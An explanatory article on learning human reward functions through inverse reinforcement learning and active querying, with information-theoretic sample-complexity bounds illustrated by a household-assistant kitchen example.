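# Passive and active observation in learning human reward functions: how many observations are needed

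## What is a reward function, and how can it be learned by watching or by asking?

A reward function is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number for how much a person wants it. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error, guided by these numbers. Engineers traditionally write the rule themselves, but they struggle to write it well for much of what people care about. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what rule would suit a household robot and warn that even rules that seem sound at first can lead to unexpected behaviour.

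The alternative is to learn the rule from the person. A system can watch whatever the person happens to do, or it can choose what to observe by asking a question, setting up a situation or altering the surroundings. Both take human time, so researchers want to know how many observations a learner needs and whether choosing them well reduces that number.

### States, actions and values in a kitchen

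Suppose a household assistant has to learn how Ruth likes her kitchen run. A state describes the situation at one moment, including how full the dishwasher is, what is on the counter and what time it is. An action is something Ruth or the assistant can do in that state, such as starting the dishwasher. Actions change the state, and the result can depend on chance (a soaked pan usually comes clean, but not always). A policy is a rule that assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each possible action.

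Rewards belong to states, but people also consider later rewards when they choose what to do. Ruth may leave a pan to soak, and put up with a full sink tonight, because it saves her scrubbing tomorrow. Her choice therefore depends on the value of each action, which is the immediate reward plus the rewards she can expect afterwards if she keeps acting as well as she can. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards further with each step of delay. This value is usually written Q*(s, a), where s is the state and a is the action.

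### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it. The learner in these algorithms knows the states, the actions and the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state, but not the reward function. It also sees behaviour that it assumes is optimal, either as a complete policy or as a finite set of trajectories (recorded runs of states and actions).

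The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, reproduces the condition that Ng and Russell derived for a finite set of states. Call the action that the person takes in each state a₁. A list of rewards R, one number per state, explains this policy exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state for someone who follows the policy. So the inequality requires that no other action leads, on average, to states of higher value than the policy's action does.

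A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because it makes every policy optimal. Many less trivial reward functions pass too. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and they use heuristics to choose among the reward functions that fit, favoring those that make the observed policy much better than the alternatives and those with smaller rewards. These heuristics select a reward function without adding evidence that it is the right one.

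### Bayesian IRL, one update at a time

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign a probability to every candidate reward function instead of searching for a single answer. They argue for this with a four-state example in which a high reward at any one of three states would explain the same behaviour. The set of candidates is called the hypothesis space, and |H| is its size. Real reward functions can vary continuously, so the space may be infinite. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore work with a finite, possibly very large, sample of candidates.

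The learner begins with a prior, the probability it assigns to each candidate reward function before observing anything. The prior can include outside knowledge, for example that most states matter little and a few matter a lot.

Next comes the likelihood: how probable the person's action would be if a given candidate were the true one. Ng and Russell assumed a person who always acts optimally. Ramachandran and Amir allow for mistakes, with a formula that most later work shares:

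P(a | s, r) = exp(β × Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q*(s, a′)),

where r is the candidate, the values Q* are those that r implies, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. This is the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best action becomes all but certain. (Ramachandran and Amir write α for it.) Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one such formula covers demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even a hand on the off switch, once the learner has specified which options the person was choosing among.

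Finally, the learner multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so they add up to one. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation.

Take three candidates for Ruth. Under "tidy" she cares most about getting the dishes done, under "quiet" she dislikes noise in the evening, and under "thrifty" she hates to waste water on a half-empty machine. It is ten at night, the dishwasher is half full, and she starts it. With made-up values, β = 1 and equal priors, the update goes like this:

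| Candidate | Value of starting it | Value of waiting | Probability that she starts it | Prior | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.333 | 0.294 | 0.694 |
| Quiet | 0 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.212 |
| Thrifty | 0 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.333 | 0.040 | 0.094 |

For "tidy", the fourth column is e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881. The products add up to 0.423, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. One action raises the probability of "tidy" from 33% to 69%. If Ruth does the same in the same situation the next night, a second update raises it to 90%. Multiplying night by night assumes that her policy stays fixed, so that each choice depends only on the current state, an assumption Ramachandran and Amir make explicitly.

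The answer depends heavily on β. With β = 0.2 the first night would have raised "tidy" to only 41%, and with β = 3 to 95%. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take β as known and note that this is usual in the field. The assumption is convenient but risky. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) concludes that setting β too high is particularly harmful. β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

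### Bits, information gain and sample complexity

To compare observations, a learner needs a measure of its uncertainty. The standard measure is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate reward function. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely candidates. Three equally likely candidates have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

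Information gain is the expected fall in that uncertainty from one observation. It is an expected value because the learner has to calculate it before the person acts. On the first night, the assistant gives a 0.42 probability to Ruth starting the machine, which would leave 1.16 bits of uncertainty, and 0.58 to her waiting, which would leave 1.29. The weighted average is 1.23 bits, so the information gain is about 0.35 bits.

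If it is noon, the dishwasher is full, and starting it is worth 2 more than waiting under all three candidates, Ruth starts it with probability 0.88 whichever candidate is true. The posterior then equals the prior, and the information gain is zero. Even a thousand such observations would not help the assistant tell which candidate is right.

Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Ruth's case needs more than the four or five nights suggested by dividing 1.58 bits by 0.35, because repeats of the same situation teach less and less, and the learner can never be fully certain about a person who sometimes slips. A larger |H| also raises the number, though far less than proportionally. The stated accuracy must also specify what the learner should be accurate about, since there are several possibilities.

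### Naming the reward function, acting well, predicting

Suppose Ruth had waited on that first night. The posterior would then be 7% for "tidy", 42% for "quiet" and 51% for "thrifty". The assistant would still be far from identifying the true reward function, because its best guess would have only a 51% chance of being right. But it would already be fairly sure what to do with a half-full dishwasher at ten at night, because "quiet" and "thrifty" both favour waiting and together have 93% of the probability.

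Bajgar and colleagues distinguish a reward-learning objective, which is to learn the reward function itself, from an apprenticeship-learning objective, which is to learn to act well. A learner that knows one action is better than another in some state can choose between them without knowing how much better it is. For apprenticeship, they use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy earns within ε of what the best policy would earn. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner can minimize its expected loss without choosing a single candidate reward function. It can average the candidates' rewards, weighted by the posterior, and act optimally for the average. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that their algorithm performs close to the expert under the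 expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

The reward function is still worth learning because circumstances change. If the machine is half full at noon, "thrifty" is still a reason to wait but "quiet" is not, so an assistant that learned only what to do in the evening can't tell whether to wait. For the longer term, the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* adds that imitation can at best match what people do, whereas a system that knew what they cared about could do better for them than they could themselves.

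Predicting the person's next action is another separate goal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) pursued it by modelling drivers' routes. Prediction requires the probability of each action, including mistakes. After seeing Ruth wait on one night, the assistant should give a 77% chance that she waits again in the same situation. The true probability is 73% if she is "quiet" and 88% if she is "thrifty", so observing more nights would improve the forecast without changing the best action. Even complete knowledge of Ruth's reward function would leave some of her choices unpredictable. If she likes two mugs equally, for example, she will pick each one half the time.

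### Who chooses what the learner sees

Observation is passive when the situations come from the person's life or from a dataset fixed in advance. It is active when the learner uses what it has already learned to choose the situation, question or environment. A questionnaire written beforehand is therefore passive, even though it consists of questions. There are several degrees of control between only watching a person and changing their environment.

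A passive learner uses whatever evidence it happens to observe. Melo and Lopes mention earlier systems whose demonstrators did not know that a system was learning from them. A passive learner can also use the results of past actions. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up by a front door, from which a robot can infer that somebody cared enough to line them up.

A learner with somewhat more control picks the state and lets the person choose the action. The assistant might ask Ruth what she would do with a half-full machine at noon. Melo and Lopes have their learner ask for the right action at the most informative states. Bajgar and colleagues let the learner pick only a starting state, from which the expert demonstrates a whole trajectory. They think this is more natural for a task like driving, where a person can more easily drive for a while in a simulator than label hundreds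 of unrelated snapshots.

Other learners build the options themselves and ask the person to choose. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that has seen someone carry a mug of coffee but is still unsure how far the mug should stay from people. It shows two paths that differ in that distance, and the person picks one. To select each pair, the robot computes the information gain for the possible pairs and takes the largest. The answer is usually modeled with the noisy-choice formula for two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. A comparison generally carries less information than a demonstration, as Bajgar and colleagues note, but people can give one even when they could not perform the task well. Answering still takes their time, so *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) has the robot stop once the expected benefit of another question is less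 than the burden of asking it.

A learner has the most control when it can change the environment in which the person acts. Bajgar and colleagues cite a method in which the learner chooses, at each step, the rules by which actions lead to new states, and then watches a full trajectory under those rules. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a teacher carefully selects the environments, so the learner remains passive. In Ruth's case, the assistant could install a silent dishwasher. She would then still have a reason to leave a half-full machine until morning if she is thrifty, but not if she only dislikes noise.

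## How does the number of observations grow with the number of candidate reward functions?

Suppose that Ruth has only ten yes/no preferences about her kitchen, such as whether mugs belong on hooks, whether pans may soak overnight and whether the radio stays on. Each candidate reward function assigns +1 or −1 to each of the ten, so |H| = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The assistant initially treats all the candidates as equally likely.

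If Ruth never makes a mistake and the assistant can ask about each preference, ten answers are enough to identify the true candidate. With twenty preferences there would be 1,048,576 candidates, and twenty answers would be enough. The number of candidates grows about a thousandfold while the number of answers only doubles, because each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates.

### The fewest answers that could be enough

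Nine yes/no questions are too few to identify one of 1,024 candidates, however well they are chosen. Nine answers can form only 2⁹ = 512 different patterns, and the assistant can name only one candidate for each pattern, so it can name at most 512 of the 1,024 and would be right at most half the time. In general, t error-free yes/no answers can single out at most 2^t candidates, so with |H| candidates, t has to be at least log₂|H|.

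Counting in bits gives the same result. The assistant starts with log₂|H| bits of uncertainty. An error-free yes/no answer provides at most one bit, and provides the full bit only when both answers are equally likely beforehand. *Bayesian information theory* (2021), a blog post, measures an answer by how many times it halves the list of candidates. If a question splits eight candidates into two and six, the answer that leaves two is worth two halvings and the answer that leaves six is worth 0.415. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.81 bits.

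An observation with more possible outcomes can carry more. Seeing which of eight shelves Ruth puts a bowl on gives up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so four such observations might in principle be enough for 1,024 candidates. Mistakes push the number up. If Ruth answers wrongly with probability p, independently each time, the most that one yes/no answer can carry is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

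Information theorists call C the capacity. It is 0.53 bits per answer when answers are right 90% of the time. A 10% error rate removes nearly half the information because the assistant doesn't know which answers are wrong. Ten bits divided by 0.53 is 18.8, so the assistant needs at least 19 answers to be nearly certain of all ten preferences, and at least 38 for twenty.

Choosing the questions well does not remove this minimum. In *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013) study a learner that picks each question based on earlier answers and stops once it is confident enough. They prove that it still needs about log₂|H|/C questions on average, plus a smaller number to confirm the leading candidate. At a 10% error rate, cutting the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion from 1% to 0.1% adds only about 1.3 questions to the confirmation step. They also give a strategy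 that approaches the minimum when there are many candidates, provided the learner has a question for every possible way of dividing them.

People can be right much less than 90% of the time when a difference is hard to notice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models people who compare two options with limited attention. If their answers split 50–50, the two options may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to see. In the second case, even many answers give the learner very little information. An answer that is right 55% of the time carries 0.007 bits, so ten bits would take about 1,400 answers. Xing concludes that the total information people attend to, rather than the number of labels, limits how well a learner can recover the reward function. Choosing questions actively cannot make up for poor attention unless it also makes people attend more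 closely.

### Fano's inequality

Dividing bits by bits leaves open how often a learner with too few observations must be wrong. Fano's inequality gives a limit. In words, the uncertainty left after the observations is at most the uncertainty about whether the learner's guess is right, plus, for the times when it is wrong, the uncertainty about which other candidate is true. For equally likely candidates, this is

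log₂|H| − I ≤ h(P) + P log₂(|H| − 1).

Here P is the probability of naming the wrong candidate, and I is the information gain from all the observations together. The term h(P) is the entropy of two possibilities, wrong with probability P and right with probability 1 − P, and it is never more than one bit. Rounding h(P) up to 1 and |H| − 1 up to |H| gives the simpler form that most papers use:

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂|H|.

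Since t observations supply at most tC bits, a learner that accepts a probability δ of being wrong needs

t ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂|H| − 1) / C.

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) works out the case of error-free yes/no observations, where C is 1. The rounding in the simple form noticeably lowers the number of answers required when the list is short. For Ruth's ten preferences, with answers that are right 90% of the time and δ at 1%, the simple form requires 17 answers and the full form 19.

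Even the full form of Fano's inequality can be weak. With nine error-free answers, it gives a lower bound of only 6.5% on the assistant's error rate, whereas counting the patterns gave 50%. Venkataramanan and Johnson (2017), in *A strong converse bound for multiple hypothesis testing*, argue that a different technique can always replace Fano's inequality and give a tighter bound. Fano's inequality remains popular because it is easy to apply, requiring only an upper limit on the information.

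That limit also applies to learners that choose their observations. Scarlett and Cevher illustrate this with group testing, in which a laboratory looks for a few infected people by testing pooled samples. The same minimum number of tests applies whether the laboratory fixes all the pools beforehand or designs each one after seeing the earlier results. When a fixed design already reaches that minimum, designing the pools one by one does not further reduce the number of tests for large populations.

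*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about human feedback. It uses Fano's inequality to derive a lower bound on the learner's error that more labels cannot reduce. The bound depends on a setting in which the person has a new target each time and the learner acts on a single message of limited capacity about it. Ruth's reward function stays the same from one answer to the next, so information about it accumulates and the bound does not apply.

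### How many observations are enough

The minimum number of observations may not be enough for any learner to succeed. One simple learner chooses the candidate under which the observations were most probable. It can choose wrongly only if some wrong candidate makes the observations at least as probable as the true one does.

Compare one wrong candidate r with the true one, r*. For each possible outcome y of an observation, multiply its probabilities under the two candidates and take the square root. Then add up the results:

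ρ = Σ √(P(y | r) × P(y | r*)).

If the two candidates predict exactly the same thing, ρ is 1. If no outcome is possible under both, ρ is 0.

Let L be the probability of all the observations under r, divided by their probability under r*. The wrong candidate r wins or ties only if L is at least 1. In that case √L is also at least 1, so the probability that r wins or ties is at most the average value of √L. When r* is true, that average is ρ for one observation and ρ^t for t independent ones. A given wrong candidate therefore wins or ties with probability at most ρ^t.

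There are |H| − 1 wrong candidates. The probability that at least one of them wins is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. If ρ now stands for the value for the closest pair of candidates, the learner is wrong with probability at most |H|ρ^t. This is no more than δ once

t ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ln(1/ρ),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

To get a feel for the numbers, imagine questions on which each candidate predicts "yes" or "no" as if by a fresh coin toss. Real questions about a kitchen are rarely this good. Any two candidates agree on half of these questions, and there the sum is 1. On the other half they disagree, and a 10% error rate gives 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6. The average is ρ = 0.8, which leads to these counts:

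| Preferences | Candidates | Minimum, error-free answers | Minimum for near-certainty, answers 90% right | Enough for a 95% chance of success, answers 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 19 | 45 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 38 | 76 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 30 | 57 | 107 |

Each additional preference doubles the list and adds about three answers to the last column, whatever the list's length. Halving δ also adds about three answers, because |H| and 1/δ enter the formula in the same way. For classic binary search with noisy answers, such as finding the hour after which Ruth minds noise, *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) also gives a count within a constant factor of log(|H|/δ).

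The denominator, ln(1/ρ), can matter much more than the logarithm in the numerator. Suppose two candidates disagree about which of two options Ruth prefers, and each puts its preferred option ahead by a reward gap of g. Under the noisy-choice model, ρ is 1/cosh(βg/2), and for small gaps ln(1/ρ) is about β²g²/8. With β = 1, shrinking the gap from 2 to 0.2 multiplies the number of observations by 87, whereas making the list of candidates a thousand times longer less than doubled it. Xing derives a lower bound with the same scaling, in which telling a gap of +g from one of −g takes on the order of 1/(β²g²) answers.

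A lower bound for IRL itself has the same structure. In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) apply Fano's inequality to a family of problems with n states and find that the learner needs on the order of n log n samples. In the case that gives this bound, the family has only n members, which accounts for the factor log n. The much larger factor n arises because each sampled step provides information on the order of 1/n. In their simulations with seven states and seven actions, every method they tried succeeded in fewer than half the trials when the number of samples was near or below the predicted minimum. However, their learner already knows the best policy and uses its samples to estimate how actions change the state, so the bound counts observations of how the kitchen works rather than observations of Ruth's choices.

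If ρ is exactly 1, the denominator is zero and no number of observations is enough. A reward function that is zero everywhere causes this problem for a learner that checks only whether behaviour is optimal.

### When each question can rule out only one candidate

Suppose Ruth wants a vase to stand on one particular spot out of 1,024, and the assistant can only point to a spot and ask, "Here?" There are again 1,024 candidates and no errors in her answers, but each "no" removes only one candidate. The assistant needs |H| − 1 = 1,023 questions in the worst case and about 512 on average.

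The minimum of ten questions is still correct here, but the assistant can't get close to it. An answer would give one bit of information if "yes" and "no" were equally likely, but the first answer is almost certain to be "no", so it gives only 0.011 bits on average. If the spots lay along a shelf and the assistant could ask "Further left?", ten questions would be enough. Both versions have the same number of candidates, so that number alone doesn't determine how many questions are needed.

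When answers are noisy, Naghshvar and colleagues' upper bound on the number of questions grows like |H| log|H| if every question on the list singles out one candidate, and like log|H| if the list is ordered. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (Mussmann, 2018) also proves logarithmic growth only under conditions on how the available questions divide the candidates.

The union bound works for the vase example if ρ accounts for the questions asked. If the assistant points to spots at random, any two candidates disagree on only 2 of the 1,024 questions. With error-free answers, ρ = 1 − 2/|H|, and the formula requires about (|H|/2) × ln(|H|/δ) questions, so |H| appears both inside the logarithm and in front of it. The number of observations grows logarithmically only if ρ stays below 1 by a fixed amount as the list gets longer. Passive observation can also fail this condition,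 though usually less badly.

### What a prior changes

So far every candidate has started with the same probability. In practice, the assistant may know what other households like. Bayes' rule, written with logarithms, shows what this knowledge is worth:

log₂ P(r* | y) = log₂ P(r*) + log₂ [P(y | r*) / P(y)].

The left side is the logarithm of the true candidate's posterior probability after the observations y. This probability has to approach 1, so its logarithm has to approach 0. The first term on the right is the logarithm of the candidate's prior probability, P(r*), and the second is the evidence from the observations. The evidence must therefore amount to −log₂ P(r*) bits. If all candidates are equally likely beforehand, P(r*) is 1/|H| and the requirement is log₂|H| bits.

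Suppose that on each of the ten preferences, independently, 90% of people give the same answer. Someone who agrees with the majority on all ten has a prior probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the assistant needs 1.5 bits to identify her. Identifying someone who departs from the majority once takes 4.7 bits, and identifying someone who departs from it on all ten takes 33 bits, over three times as many as with equal priors. The average across people is the entropy of the prior, which is 4.7 bits here. Naghshvar and colleagues' lower bound uses this entropy in place of log₂|H| when the learner's initial probabilities are unequal.

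If the assistant asks about the ten preferences in turn, it needs ten error-free answers from everyone, because an answer that goes against the majority provides 3.3 bits and an expected one only 0.15. To benefit from the prior, the assistant has to ask questions that split the probability evenly, rather than the list of candidates. It might first ask whether Ruth agrees with the majority on everything. Such questions reduce the average to about five, but a very unusual person may have to answer more than thirty.

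A prior can also rule out candidates. Suppose there are 100 things Ruth might care about. If any combination is possible, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations and the assistant needs 100 bits to find the right one. If it knows that she cares about exactly three, there are 161,700 combinations and 17.3 bits are enough. But if it is wrong about this, the true combination has a prior of zero. Identifying it would take infinitely many bits, so the assistant would never find it. *Bayesian information theory* gives the example of a learner whose only hypothesis is an endless row of zeros, and which has no hypothesis left after it sees a 1.

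### Predicting well without identifying the candidate

For many purposes, the assistant only has to predict what Ruth would want in most of the situations that come up. Learning theory has a standard bound for this goal. The bound assumes that the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, that Ruth's choices are error-free, and that the true reward function is on the list. The assistant may pick any candidate that fits everything it has seen.

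Call a candidate bad if its predictions are wrong in more than a fraction ε of situations. A bad candidate fits one random observation with probability below 1 − ε, and it fits t of them with probability below (1 − ε)^t, which is at most e^(−εt). By the union bound, the probability that any bad candidate survives is at most |H|e^(−εt). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

t ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

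With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, the bound is 100 observations for ten preferences and 169 for twenty. These numbers are much higher than ten and twenty because the learner cannot choose what it observes, and because the bound has to hold for every list of that size and every distribution of situations.

Prediction is a more lenient goal than identification because it tolerates mistakes in rare situations. Suppose two candidates differ only over whether Ruth wants the good china out when her sister visits, which affects one situation in a thousand. A learner that picks the wrong candidate still predicts correctly 99.9% of the time, so it passes the test at ε = 10%. To identify the reward function, it must tell the two apart. If it can only observe random situations, ε has to shrink to 0.001 and the bound rises to nearly 10,000 observations. One error-free answer is enough if it can ask about the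 china directly. Naghshvar and colleagues point out that a learner that can ask about any situation does not depend on how often that situation occurs.

Approximate identification lies between these two goals. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for it, in which the learner only has to come close to the true candidate. This version replaces |H| with the number of candidates divided by the number close enough to a single guess. If the assistant may get one of Ruth's ten preferences wrong, each guess covers 11 candidates, and the requirement falls from 10 bits to log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5. This tolerance treats all ten preferences alike, whereas the prediction bound allows mistakes only where they rarely matter.

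The assumption of error-free choices is not essential for predicting well. Cao uses a bound of the type known as PAC-Bayes, which limits how far a learner's true error can exceed its error on the observations it has seen. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

√[(KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ)) / (2t)].

Here Q is the prior and P is the learner's final distribution over candidates. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from Q. Because of the square root, halving the excess takes four times as many observations. If the learner settles on a single candidate, the divergence equals −ln of that candidate's prior probability, which is again ln|H| when all candidates have equal priors. If P stays spread over many similar candidates, the divergence can remain finite even when the list is infinite and ln|H| is useless.

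## What does the size of the hypothesis space mean when rewards are not a finite list?

Ruth may mind a late dishwasher slightly, a great deal or anything in between. Because her preferences come in degrees rather than as yes or no, her reward function can take infinitely many forms. Then log₂|H| is infinite, and the formulas for a finite list give no usable number. But a learner rarely has to tell every pair of candidates apart. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour, or that differ very little, can count as one. |H| is then replaced by the number of candidates that differ enough to matter.

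### Counting policies, cells and features

Suppose Ruth always acts optimally and the assistant watches her in one unchanging kitchen. The assistant can never distinguish between two reward functions that lead her to the same policy, so it makes sense to count policies. With S states and A actions, a deterministic policy picks one of A actions in each state, which gives A^S policies. The logarithm is S log₂ A, which grows linearly with the number of states. For 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ policies, or 200 bits. An error-free answer to "What would you do here?" supplies at most 2 bits, so the assistant needs at least 100 answers, one for each state.

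Taking the logarithm helps less here than it did with a list of preferences, because each yes/no fact used to describe the kitchen doubles the number of states. With 20 such facts, there are 1,048,576 states, and choosing among the policies takes about two million bits.

Counting policies also ignores how strongly Ruth prefers one thing to another. Strength matters if she sometimes makes mistakes, since she makes more of them when the difference is small, and it matters if her circumstances change. To account for it, the learner can divide the range of possible rewards into cells and treat everything inside a cell as the same. If each reward lies between −1 and 1 and an error of up to ε is acceptable, each cell can be 2ε wide, so one reward needs 1/ε cells and d separate rewards need (1/ε)^d. The smallest number of cells needed is called the covering number, and its logarithm here is d log₂(1/ε).

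The number d is smaller if rewards depend on features, which are measurable aspects of a situation such as the noise after ten o'clock or the number of dirty plates. A linear reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Ten features require ten weights, however many states the kitchen has. With ε at 0.1, the different ways of counting give these sizes:

| What the learner has to find | Number of possibilities | Bits |
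|---|---|---|
| The best of 4 actions in each of 100 states | 4¹⁰⁰ | 200 |
| A reward for each of 100 states | 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 |
| Weights on 10 known features | 10¹⁰ | 33 |
| Weights on 3 features out of 100, without knowing which 3 | about 1.6 × 10⁸ | 27 |

Halving ε adds only one bit per weight. The number of observations needed rises faster, roughly fourfold when choices are noisy, because the reward gaps the learner has to detect are half as large.

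### Bounds that count steps in the environment

Several theorems give the number of observations IRL needs when any reward function is possible, but most count observations of the environment rather than of a person. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) uses the same set-up as their later lower bound, in which the person's policy is known and the learner estimates the transition probabilities from sampled steps. The learner has to find a reward function that makes this policy optimal under the true probabilities.

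They assume a margin m. That is, there must be some reward function, scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1, for which the policy's action always leads to next states worth at least m more on average than any other action does. Their method looks for the smallest reward function that satisfies Ng and Russell's inequality with room to spare. If the estimated probabilities are accurate enough, this reward function also works with the true ones. The number of steps that is enough for this is of order

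S² log(SA) / m².

The S² arises because small errors in the transition probabilities grow by a factor of up to about S over successive steps, and reducing an error by a factor of S takes S² times as many samples.

The margin can matter far more than the number of states. In one of the paper's simulations, with seven states and seven actions, the margin m was about 0.0032. S² log(SA) is about 190 and 1/m² is about 98,000, so the formula gives roughly 19 million steps even without its constants. With sample sizes of that order, the method succeeded in almost every trial. If the margin is zero, no finite number of steps is enough, because the slightest error in the estimates can leave no reward function that fits.

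The formula also leaves out the full theorem's factor of 1/α. The theorem requires that every state be reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least α. The probabilities of reaching the S states add up to at most 1, so α is at most 1/S and the full bound grows at least as fast as S³.

The lower bound from Komanduru and Honorio, of order S log S, is about a factor of S⁴ below the upper bound for the same problems. The gap looks much smaller if the margin is ignored, but the problems used to prove the lower bound have a margin m that shrinks as states are added, with m² close to 1/(2S³). Putting that margin into the simplified upper bound gives S⁵ log S. The number of observations needed could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

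### Why adaptive choice does not help in the worst case

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) closed this gap for a different goal. Its learner estimates the feasible set, which contains every reward function that makes the person's behaviour optimal. The learner succeeds if every reward function in the true set is within ε, at every state and action, of some function in the estimated set, and vice versa. It can query any state, action and time step. Each query counts as one sample and returns a next state and the person's own action in the queried state.

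They prove that, with probability of failure at most δ, any such learner needs on the order of

(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

samples in the worst case. H here is the horizon, meaning the number of steps in an episode, and has nothing to do with the hypothesis space. If the environment follows the same rules at every step, H² replaces H³. For moderate δ the second S dominates, so doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the cost.

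The second S arises in the same way as the bits in the table. In the hardest problems, an action slightly raises the chance of reaching half of the possible next states and lowers the chance of reaching the others. There are on the order of 2^S sufficiently different patterns, so by Fano's inequality the learner needs on the order of S bits to find the right one. It must do this separately for each action in each state.

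Uniform sampling takes one sample from every combination of state, action and time step, and repeats this until the estimates are good enough. The number of samples it needs matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound also applies to learners that choose each query based on all earlier observations, so if any reward function is possible, adaptive choice cannot improve the worst-case rate by more than those factors.

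This theorem, too, assumes that the learner already knows the person's policy, so it counts only the observations needed to learn how the environment works. Metelli and colleagues treat learning the policy separately. If Ruth always does the same thing in the same state, the learner has to ask about each state once, which takes S queries, or HS if her habits also depend on the time step. The 100 answers from the policy count are therefore enough as well as necessary. Choosing questions adaptively doesn't reduce this number, because her action in one state gives no information about her action in another, and each new state provides 2 bits whatever the order of the questions.

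If Ruth varies her behaviour, the number of queries needed is larger but still linear in S. Suppose she takes each action she ever uses in a state at least 10% of the time she is there. For 100 states and δ at 5%, the paper's lower bound is then about 710 queries. The bound grows without limit as that minimum frequency falls towards zero, because the learner can no longer rule out an action just because it hasn't seen Ruth take it. The calculation assumes Ruth takes only optimal actions, so seeing an action once proves that it is optimal. This doesn't hold under the noisy-choice model, where she could have taken the action by mistake.

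Uniform sampling also differs from passive observation, because a learner that visits every state equally often already has a great deal of control. A passive learner sees only the states Ruth visits, some of them every evening and others once a year. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the union bound to estimate how many trajectories a passive learner needs to see every state the person ever visits. If there are 100 such states and the rarest turns up on one evening in 100, about 760 evenings are enough for a 95% chance of seeing them all. The result on uniform sampling also applies to the worst case, so an algorithm such as AceIRL, which decides where to explore as it learns, may still do better than uniform sampling on an easier problem.

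### Restrictions that help and restrictions that do not

Ruling out some reward functions does not necessarily reduce the number of observations needed. Suppose rewards may depend only on states, and Ruth always picks a dishwasher program that gets the glasses clean 51% of the time over one that does so 50% of the time. An assistant that has estimated the first program's success rate at 49% will conclude that she prefers dirty glasses. Metelli and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a tiny error in the transition probabilities can put the estimated set of reward functions far from the true one. This problem does not arise when rewards may also depend on the action, since Ruth could then like the program itself. Metelli and colleagues add that state-based rewards may still be learnable in some other way.

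Linear structure is more useful, but how much it helps depends on what the learner is trying to find. *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies environments in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Estimating the whole feasible set still takes at least on the order of S observations of the person, even if she always takes the same action in a given state and the learner can ask about any state.

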